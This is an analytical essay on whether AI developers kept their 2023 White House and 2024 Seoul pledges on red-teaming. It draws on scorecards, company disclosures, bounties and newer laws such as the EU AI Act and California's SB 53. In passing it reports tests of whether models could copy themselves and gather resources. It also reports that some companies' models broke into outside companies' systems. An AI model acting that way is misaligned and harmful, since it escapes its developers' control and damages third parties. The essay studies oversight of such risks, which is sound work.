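In its survey, the institute also asked whether outside tests came before the companies' own staff had broad access to the model. OpenAI said the tests finished afterwards, and Meta said they finished before. The institute's summary lists OpenAI as the only company to disclose the timing, but its own record shows that Meta did too. OpenAI's answer doesn't show that it broke the Seoul pledge, because the pledge leaves open whether internal use counts as deployment. But it does mean that staff across OpenAI began using GPT-5.5 before any outsider had finished checking it.

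#### Internal testing

The strongest evidence of red teaming in internal testing concerns biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic had nine biology experts and two chemistry experts red-team Opus 4.7. The experts found the model good at combining published knowledge but weak at tasks that needed new approaches, and they had to guide it heavily towards a catastrophic plan. Google had experts work through attack scenarios stage by stage, and compared the model's help with what the experts could find on the web.

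Much of Google's evidence comes from its report on Gemini 3 Pro, the previous model, because the Gemini 3.1 Pro model card refers readers to that report for details. Google did run new tests on 3.1 Pro, including cyber tests on which the new model did better than its predecessor. But for details of red-teaming for biological risks, readers still have to rely partly on a description of work on the older model.

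The entries for OpenAI and Meta consist mostly of structured evaluations. Their staff may also have done red teaming that the entries omit, because the institute was looking for dangerous-capability evaluations and recorded red teaming only where it was part of them. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5, for example, mentions some red teaming.

For xAI's Grok 4.1, the institute lists question sets and standard tasks on biology, chemistry, cybersecurity, deception and flattery. Many of these tests are also used by other developers. These tests show that xAI evaluated its model, but not that anyone adapted an attack to the model's behavior. The institute found no evaluations for Mistral Large 3. Zhipu reported that GLM-5 scored 43.2% on CyberGym, a test of finding flaws in real software, but presented the score as an achievement rather than a measure of risk.

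#### Independent review and bounties

The institute found no independent review of safety evaluations for any of the nine companies' flagship models. It defines such a review as outside experts checking whether the company's tests were accurate and well designed. Neither pledge requires this, so a company without a review hasn't broken either one. The evidence also predates OpenAI's embedded assessments.

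Bounties are relevant to the White House pledge and to the matching item in the Seoul opening passage. Anthropic runs a private programme that pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak. xAI's programme covers ordinary security flaws but explicitly excludes the behaviour of its models. The institute praises Meta in its summary because the company's bounties "cover catastrophic risk factors", but according to the evidence sheet, the programme for Meta AI is restricted to privacy and security problems, such as extracting training data. The evidence sheet is more specific and therefore preferable to the summary.

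#### The companies' defence of paid testing

The reviewers complained that payments from developers limit the independence of outside testers, and singled out Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Both defended the payments in the survey. Google said it checks each tester's independence in advance and never makes payment depend on the tester's conclusions. OpenAI said neither it nor its testers consider free access to its models a financial incentive, because the testers use that access mainly for the evaluations. It listed only METR and the two government institutes as testers with no financial ties to it.

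The companies have the stronger argument, because their control over publication threatens independence more than the fees do. The companies criticised are also the ones that disclosed the most. The institute has no information on whether Anthropic and Meta pay their testers, so the reviewers had less to criticise them for.

### Zhipu and the other signatories outside the United States

Asked in the survey whether it had commissioned independent organisations to test its model for dangerous capabilities before release, Zhipu chose the answer "no such external pre-deployment testing was commissioned". This may be the closest thing to an admission of a broken Seoul promise.

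Zhipu still has several possible defences. The question covered only organisations with no financial or governance ties to the company, so a contractor with such ties could have red-teamed the model. Zhipu could also argue that its model was out of scope because it did not match the most advanced ones. It is also unclear which model Zhipu meant, since the institute applies the answer to GLM-5 but the list of models printed with the survey questions gives the older GLM-4.6. None of this is evidence that outsiders tested the model, and Zhipu has published no framework explaining its approach.

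The institute suggests that Chinese companies make few voluntary safety commitments partly because they respond to the state's laws, standards and guidance instead. That may explain why Alibaba and DeepSeek never signed the Seoul pledge, but it is a weaker excuse for Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, which did. The institute also found no binding national rule in China that explicitly covers the risks of frontier AI or sets out how to assess them, so a company could have followed the law and still skipped the tests it had pledged to run.

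The only evidence on G42 and Naver in these comparisons is that each has a framework. Both companies did what they committed to in the numbered paragraphs, unlike Mistral and Zhipu. But neither Wang and colleagues nor the Future of Life Institute examined how G42 and Naver test their models. The same is true of Samsung, whose framework covers a different kind of product. These comparisons therefore don't show whether any of the three kept the red-teaming promise.

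### Where the scorecards disagree

The table combines the 2023 policy scores, METR's count of frameworks and the institute's grades for risk assessment. A dash means the source did not cover the company.

| Company | Policy score, 2023 | Seoul framework by December 2025 | Risk assessment, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | Yes | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | Yes | C+ |
| OpenAI | 74% | Yes | C+ |
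| Microsoft | 75% | Yes | – |
| Amazon | 58% | Yes | – |
| Meta | 48% | Yes | D+ |
| xAI | – | Yes | D− |
| Mistral | – | No | F |
| Zhipu | – | No | F |
| G42, Naver | – | Yes | – |
| Samsung | – | For on-device AI only | – |

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI do well throughout, but their order changes. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) gave Anthropic the best score in every area. The summer 2026 edition ranked OpenAI first in risk assessment because it had broader evaluations and more varied outside testers, though all three companies received the same letter grade.

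The sharpest disagreement is about Meta. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues ranked it last in 2023, 27 percentage points behind Google DeepMind, but Wang and colleagues later gave the two companies the same score for red teaming. The results differ because Meta was releasing the weights of its models at the time. In the 2023 ranking, Meta lost most points on the security of model weights and on preventing misuse. A company that lets anyone download a model cannot keep its weights secret, and it has little power to monitor users or withdraw the model later. Those are serious concerns, but they are separate from whether anyone red-teamed the model before release, and Wang and colleagues scored red teaming on its own.

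Meta fell behind Google again in the 2026 index, this time for less obvious reasons. The reviewers said Meta had not tested whether Muse Spark could manipulate people, but the institute found no such tests for GPT-5.5 either, and OpenAI got a C+. Meta also named more outside firms than Google, gave them a version of the model not trained to refuse, and said they finished testing before its staff had broad access. The reviewers may have thought Meta's tests were of lower quality, which readers cannot judge from a list of tests and testers, or given more weight to other indicators. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right because the institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential.

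## Whether the pledges changed conduct, and what now binds companies

A company that already red-teamed its models in early 2023 could sign the White House pledge and keep it in full without changing what it did. The scorecards measure compliance, so even a perfect score doesn't show whether the pledge had any effect. Finding out requires knowing what the companies did before they signed and estimating what they would have done without the pledge.

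### What companies did before July 2023

OpenAI had done most of what commitment 1 describes before it made the pledge. It began recruiting outside experts about seven months before it released GPT-4 in March 2023, and it used more than 50, according to its technical report on the model. The Alignment Research Center, an outside group, tested whether early versions of GPT-4 could copy themselves and gather resources. Self-replication is the most unusual of the five areas in the White House commitments, and OpenAI published a result on it four months before the pledge.

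Anthropic had also red-teamed its models before the July pledge. In 2022 it published a large collection of attacks on them by people it had hired to carry them out. According to Anthropic's *Red teaming and model evaluations*, one of its red-teaming datasets has been downloaded hundreds of thousands of times. When the company supported including red teaming in the pledge, it was already largely keeping that commitment.

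Inflection AI wrote in *The precautionary principle* that its safety team continuously tests its models and works with outside experts. But it listed this among "today's commitments", so it is unclear how much of this the company was already doing.

Diamond (2023), in *Leading AI companies commit to outside testing of AI systems*, reported for CNN that White House officials acknowledged some companies had already put some of the commitments into practice. He wrote that most already red-teamed internally, but that the agreement by all seven to let outside experts test their systems before release was new. *Biden makes new deal with leading AI companies*, a note by the law firm Slaughter and May, makes a similar point about testing. A news summary, *AI Firms Agree to Voluntary Guidelines*, suggests that the companies may already have been following most of the commitments.

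The pledge could therefore have changed little about internal red teaming at the leading developers. Any effect is more likely to appear in outside testing, the less common risk areas and publication, where there was more left to change.

### The reviews of 2024

The Benton Institute's *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?* summarises MIT Technology Review's analysis of the original signatories' replies in July 2024. The magazine concluded that companies were doing more red teaming, but that it was unclear whether the commitments had caused the increase.

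Two academics the magazine consulted were cautious. Merve Hickok of the University of Michigan saw some good practices in how companies treated their own products, but she found the companies "nowhere near" what was needed in governance and the protection of rights (Hindi, 2024, *Hickok*). That standard is broader than anything the companies had promised, so her criticism isn't evidence that they broke a pledge. Brandie Nonnecke of the CITRIS Policy Lab said the companies are "essentially writing the exam by which they are evaluated" (CITRIS, *Nonnecke weighs in on AI companies’ self-regulation*). Her point applies more directly to red teaming, where a developer may choose the testers, the questions and which results to publish.

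Transformer published a harsher review the same month. Zach Stein-Perlman, the main critic in it, thought that most companies had technically met most commitments, but often through weak measures that the vague wording allowed. Grant Fergusson of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a digital rights group, complained that even when companies claimed comprehensive red teaming, outsiders did not know what they had tested for or found.

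Stein-Perlman also said that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could self-replicate. Meta replied that it had no specific test for this but did assess autonomous cyber capabilities, which could be a precursor. This reasonably answers the charge that Meta ignored the risk, since a model that cannot break into other computers would find it hard to spread. But Meta was conceding that, a year after signing, it had no specific test for one of the five areas the pledge names.

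Meta's reply is some of the best evidence on whether the pledge had an effect. OpenAI had arranged a self-replication test before signing, and Meta still had none a year after signing. The pledge does not seem to have changed either company's approach to self-replication testing, at least by mid-2024. The evidence on Microsoft is weaker because Stein-Perlman was inferring from what Microsoft had published.

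#### The companies' answers in November

By late 2024 the companies were describing their compliance with more confidence. Miller (2024) collected progress reports from the original signatories for the news service MLex, in *We follow safety commitments, say US AI players. But is self-regulation enough?* All of them said they ran internal and external tests on their latest systems before release. Anthropic and OpenAI said they also tested with the British and American government institutes before launching their newest models. Inflection sent only a general statement from its chief executive.

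In September, Ben Buchanan, President Biden's special adviser on AI, had gone further, saying that companies had "lived up to" their promise to publish a model card with each major new system, showing the tests they had run. That assessment is too generous, because commitment 6 also requires companies to publish the results of adversarial testing, which Wang and colleagues could not find for Amazon, Google or Meta.

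Former employees disputed the companies' account of their incentives. Miller reports that William Saunders, who had worked at OpenAI for three years, told a Senate committee that AI companies put deployment ahead of rigorous testing. He saw a real risk that they would miss dangerous capabilities in future systems. Saunders knew the company directly, but he also had a grievance, having resigned after OpenAI cut back his team.

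David Evan Harris, who had worked on responsible AI at Meta, argued before the committee that when one company acts responsibly, a less responsible competitor fills the gap. He recalled that Facebook tried in 2018 to show its users fewer viral videos, and that TikTok took the audience Facebook gave up (Harris, 2024). He called the White House commitments positive steps but insufficient.

The comparison is imperfect, because a few more weeks of red teaming costs a company less than giving up a popular kind of content. It still applies to launch dates, because longer testing delays release. A pledge that all the main competitors sign could solve this problem by slowing everyone equally, but only if each company can tell whether the others are keeping it, and the White House set up no way for them to do so.

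### Progress pages, and one that changed

The White House did not ask for progress reports, so companies reported when they chose to. Salesforce published *Tracking Our Progress on the White House Voluntary AI Commitments* (2024) about a year after signing. Other companies answered questions individually. The Brennan Center for Justice (2025) published emails in which it asked Amazon's press office in December 2024 what the company had done about its 2023 pledge. The press office promised to respond by the following week.

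Anthropic's web page listing its voluntary commitments shows the limits of such pages as evidence. In November 2024 the page listed eight sets of commitments, with the White House pledge fourth (Anthropic, 2024). In early March 2025 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, noticed that the pledge had been removed. Anthropic appeared to have given no notice of the change, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website*.

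People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025) reports co-founder Jack Clark's reply that the deletion was not "a change in substance" and that Anthropic still followed the commitments. He promised a fix, and by 28 August Anthropic (2025) had restored the White House pledge, listed fourth, which supports his explanation. But an outside group had to notice the deletion, and a smaller company might have had nobody watching.

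Anthropic's description of its red teaming is almost identical in the 2024, 2025 and 2026 versions. In each, Anthropic says it uses both internal and external red teaming, as one of several techniques it "may employ". This describes a general practice and does not commit the company to red-team any particular model. In the 2024 and 2025 versions, Anthropic links this passage to the Seoul commitments and two other international pledges but not to the White House pledge, so it does not present its red teaming as a result of that pledge.

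Two small edits made the page less specific. In 2024 Anthropic wrote that it "works" with outside evaluators such as the government institutes, and from 2025 that it "has worked" with them. It also went from promising a card with each new model release to promising one with each new model family. The second edit may only have removed an inconsistency, because elsewhere in the 2024 version Anthropic had already limited cards to new families. Still, the White House pledge calls for a report on every significant new release within scope, and a family can include several such releases.

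### Did signing make a difference?

The case that the pledges mattered rests mostly on how companies behaved in public. Before July 2023, the seven companies had never jointly agreed to let outsiders test their systems before release. Once they had, critics could ask a company that skipped this step to explain why. When critics complained about missing safety reports in 2025, Google said its release was experimental, rather than denying that it owed anyone a report, and OpenAI said that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. By arguing about the scope of the promise, both companies treated it as something others could hold them to.

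Later rules also drew on the pledge. President Biden expanded on it in an executive order in October 2023, and the governments at Seoul reused its headings. Transformer reported that Shannon Kellogg, Amazon's vice president of public policy, told an industry audience in 2024 that the commitments had become a foundation for work with policymakers. In 2023 Bruce Reed, the White House deputy chief of staff, told Diamond that external red teaming would "help pave the way for government oversight". Government testing expanded in the following years, though the British institute owed at least as much to the Bletchley summit as to the pledge.

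The main argument against the view that the pledges changed conduct is that the companies with the best red-teaming records include those that were already red-teaming before they signed. At least one of them had asked for the promise. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang and colleagues suggested that the early signatories scored higher because their business practices already fitted the commitments better, which would mean that the White House first approached the companies most likely to comply.

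A company that red-teamed more in 2025 than in 2022 might have done so for reasons other than its pledge. Models became much more capable over that period, which gave companies stronger reasons of their own to look for dangerous abilities. The British and American governments also set up institutes with staff who could do the testing. Companies might also have been responding to customers worried about security.

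The clearest new action after the pledge was the founding of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for sharing safety research. The companies had promised to "establish or join" such a forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded this one soon afterwards, in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. But it was founded so quickly that it was probably already in preparation, and the promise it fulfils concerns sharing information, not testing models.

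The pledge probably had little effect on how the leading developers red-teamed their models internally. It more plausibly affected what they felt obliged to publish and explain. Both conclusions are uncertain because nobody has published the evidence needed to test them.

#### What evidence would settle it

The usual way to measure the effect of a policy is to compare the change among those who adopted it with the change among those who did not:

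effect = (signatories after − signatories before) − (others after − others before)

Suppose, with invented figures, that signatories' average time for outside testing rose from 5 days per release to 12, while other companies' rose from 1 day to 6. The estimated effect of signing is 2 days, the difference between the signatories' 7-day increase and the others' 5-day increase. This assumes that signatories' testing time would also have risen by 5 days if they hadn't signed.

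This comparison can't be made for the White House pledge because there are no suitable companies. xAI, Mistral AI and DeepSeek never signed it, but all three were founded in 2023 and have no earlier record to compare. xAI and Mistral also signed at Seoul in May 2024, so from then on they had a pledge. Apple signed the White House pledge a year after the others and could serve as a comparison for that year, but it signed only after launching Apple Intelligence, its main set of generative AI features, and had released little before that.

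Records from inside the companies would be more useful. A launch checklist rewritten in August 2023 to require outside testers would be good evidence of an effect, as would an outside testing contract that cites the pledge. The best evidence would be a decision to delay a release because outside testers had not finished. But if a company's red-teaming budget and staff grew at the same rate before and after July 2023, the pledge probably made no difference at that company. Companies could publish such figures without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

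### When the White House pledge expires

In both versions of the pledge, the companies state that they intend the commitments to remain in effect "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". Several laws on frontier AI now exist, so a company could argue that its promise has lapsed. Whether it has lapsed depends on three phrases in that statement.

The first is "regulations", because the White House did not specify whose. The context suggests American federal ones, since the companies made the promise to the federal government while, as Diamond reported, Congress and the White House were developing more comprehensive rules. If so, a European or Californian law cannot end the pledge. A company could answer that the sentence does not exclude those laws, and that they bind it just as firmly.

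The phrase "substantially the same issues" is a bigger obstacle for such a company. The eight commitments cover subjects ranging from biological weapons to watermarks, bias and the protection of children, whereas the new American state laws deal mainly with catastrophic risks. The clause refers to "these voluntary commitments" as a single package, so the more natural reading is that a law covering only part of the package leaves the whole pledge in effect. One could also read the clause as applying to each commitment separately, so that the promise on weapons lapses while the promise on bias survives.

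The third phrase, "come into force", excludes laws that have passed but not yet started.

Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report red-teaming results to the federal government, which is the closest the United States has come to a federal rule on the same subject. The parties apparently did not think the order had triggered the clause and ended the pledge, since Apple signed the pledge nine months later. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but as Wang and colleagues note, this did not undo the companies' commitments. Two months after the revocation, Clark stated that Anthropic still followed them. The White House pledge therefore appears to remain in effect. The Seoul text, as AGORA reproduces it, has no equivalent clause that would have ended its commitments.

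### What the law now requires

The European Union has gone furthest, by making red-teaming a legal duty. Article 55 of its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing". The EU's code of practice sets out one way to comply. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, but companies that don't sign must still show that they meet the Act's requirements.

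California's SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework for catastrophic risks. The law does not require red teaming, but a company that promises it in its framework can now be fined for breaking that promise. The company can still rewrite the framework, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change.

| Part of the pledge | EU AI Act | EU code of practice | California SB 53 |
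|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 August 2025; fines possible from 2 August 2026 | Published July 2025 | 1 January 2026 |
| Models covered | General-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | Same | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; fuller duties above $500 million in annual revenue |
| Red teaming | Required | Required, with detail on methods | Only if the company's framework promises it |
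| Outside testers | Not required by Article 55 | Required, with exceptions | Company must disclose how far they were involved |
| Named risks | Systemic risks, including to safety and fundamental rights | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; cyber; loss of control; harmful manipulation | Catastrophic risks from weapons, cyberattacks, serious crimes and loss of control |
| Publication | Documentation goes to regulators | Public summary where needed to deal with the risks | Report at or before deployment, with a summary of results |
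| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None of its own | $1 million per violation |

The AI Act itself does not require third-party audits of general-purpose models. Miller, who wrote in 2024 that the Act requires third-party audits, also noted that none of the companies' updates used the word "audit". The code does require companies to use independent outside evaluators, unless the new model is at least as safe as one the company has already assessed, or the company searched early and could not find qualified evaluators. Developers of models on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the Act.

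Like paragraph VIII of the Seoul commitments, California's law lets a company that involved no outside evaluators comply by disclosing that. But the law is much stricter than either pledge on timing. A large developer must publish its report before or when it deploys a new frontier model, and "deploy" means making the model available to others, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. If the law had been in force in 2025, the late model cards for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 would have been hard to defend, provided the models were above the threshold.

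New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature amended it to follow California's approach, which requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The maximum fine rises to $3 million for repeat violations. Illinois has its own measure, SB 315, which this comparison does not cover.

Anthropic (2026) says it published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 to comply with SB 53 and other rules, and that it keeps its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy. The voluntary policy sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. The compliance framework also covers cyberattacks, radiological and nuclear threats, and harmful manipulation. Anthropic was already testing for some of these additional risks, so the law may not have led to new tests, but it did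 lead to a written policy on them that a regulator can enforce.

### Testing agreements and the 2026 accord

In the United States, government testing of models still depends on agreements with companies. OpenAI and Anthropic made agreements in 2024, and the Commerce Department announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). xAI's agreement went beyond what the company had promised at Seoul.

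In August, the White House began talks with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic on a framework for cyber tests, after models from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into outside companies' systems. Channel Insider's *White House Meets OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic on AI Cyber Tests* notes that important details were still missing.

On 29 September, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a broader accord. Amazon and Microsoft, which had both signed in July 2023, did not sign this one. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it claims, which was no one's job under the 2023 pledge. But auditors do not red-team, so a company could comply with the accord and still fall short on external red teaming.

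The accord is voluntary and creates no legal duties, so it cannot count as one of the "regulations" that would end the 2023 pledge. Five companies have now signed both, each made to a different president, and neither is legally binding.

### What only the pledges cover

None of the three laws compared above fully replaces the red-teaming pledge, and the widest gap is in external red teaming. Neither California nor New York requires a company to have outsiders attack its model before release, and the European requirement comes from a code that companies can decline to sign. In the United States, a company that stopped using outside red-teamers would break its pledge to the White House, but it probably wouldn't break any law unless its own framework had promised to use them.

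Bias is another gap, because SB 53 deals only with catastrophic harm. In Europe, the four risks that every signatory of the code must assess do not include bias, though the Commission could in principle demand tests for it because the Act's definition of systemic risk mentions fundamental rights. Laws against discrimination in hiring or lending apply to how people use a model and do not require its developer to red-team it for bias before release.

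The laws also leave out many companies that signed the pledge. The White House text of September 2023 can cover a model of any size, but the laws set thresholds of computing power or revenue that smaller developers such as Stability AI probably do not reach. Companies that mainly build on other developers' models, such as Salesforce and Palantir, may also have few or no models above those thresholds. The pledge may still be the only promise to red-team that anyone can hold these companies to.
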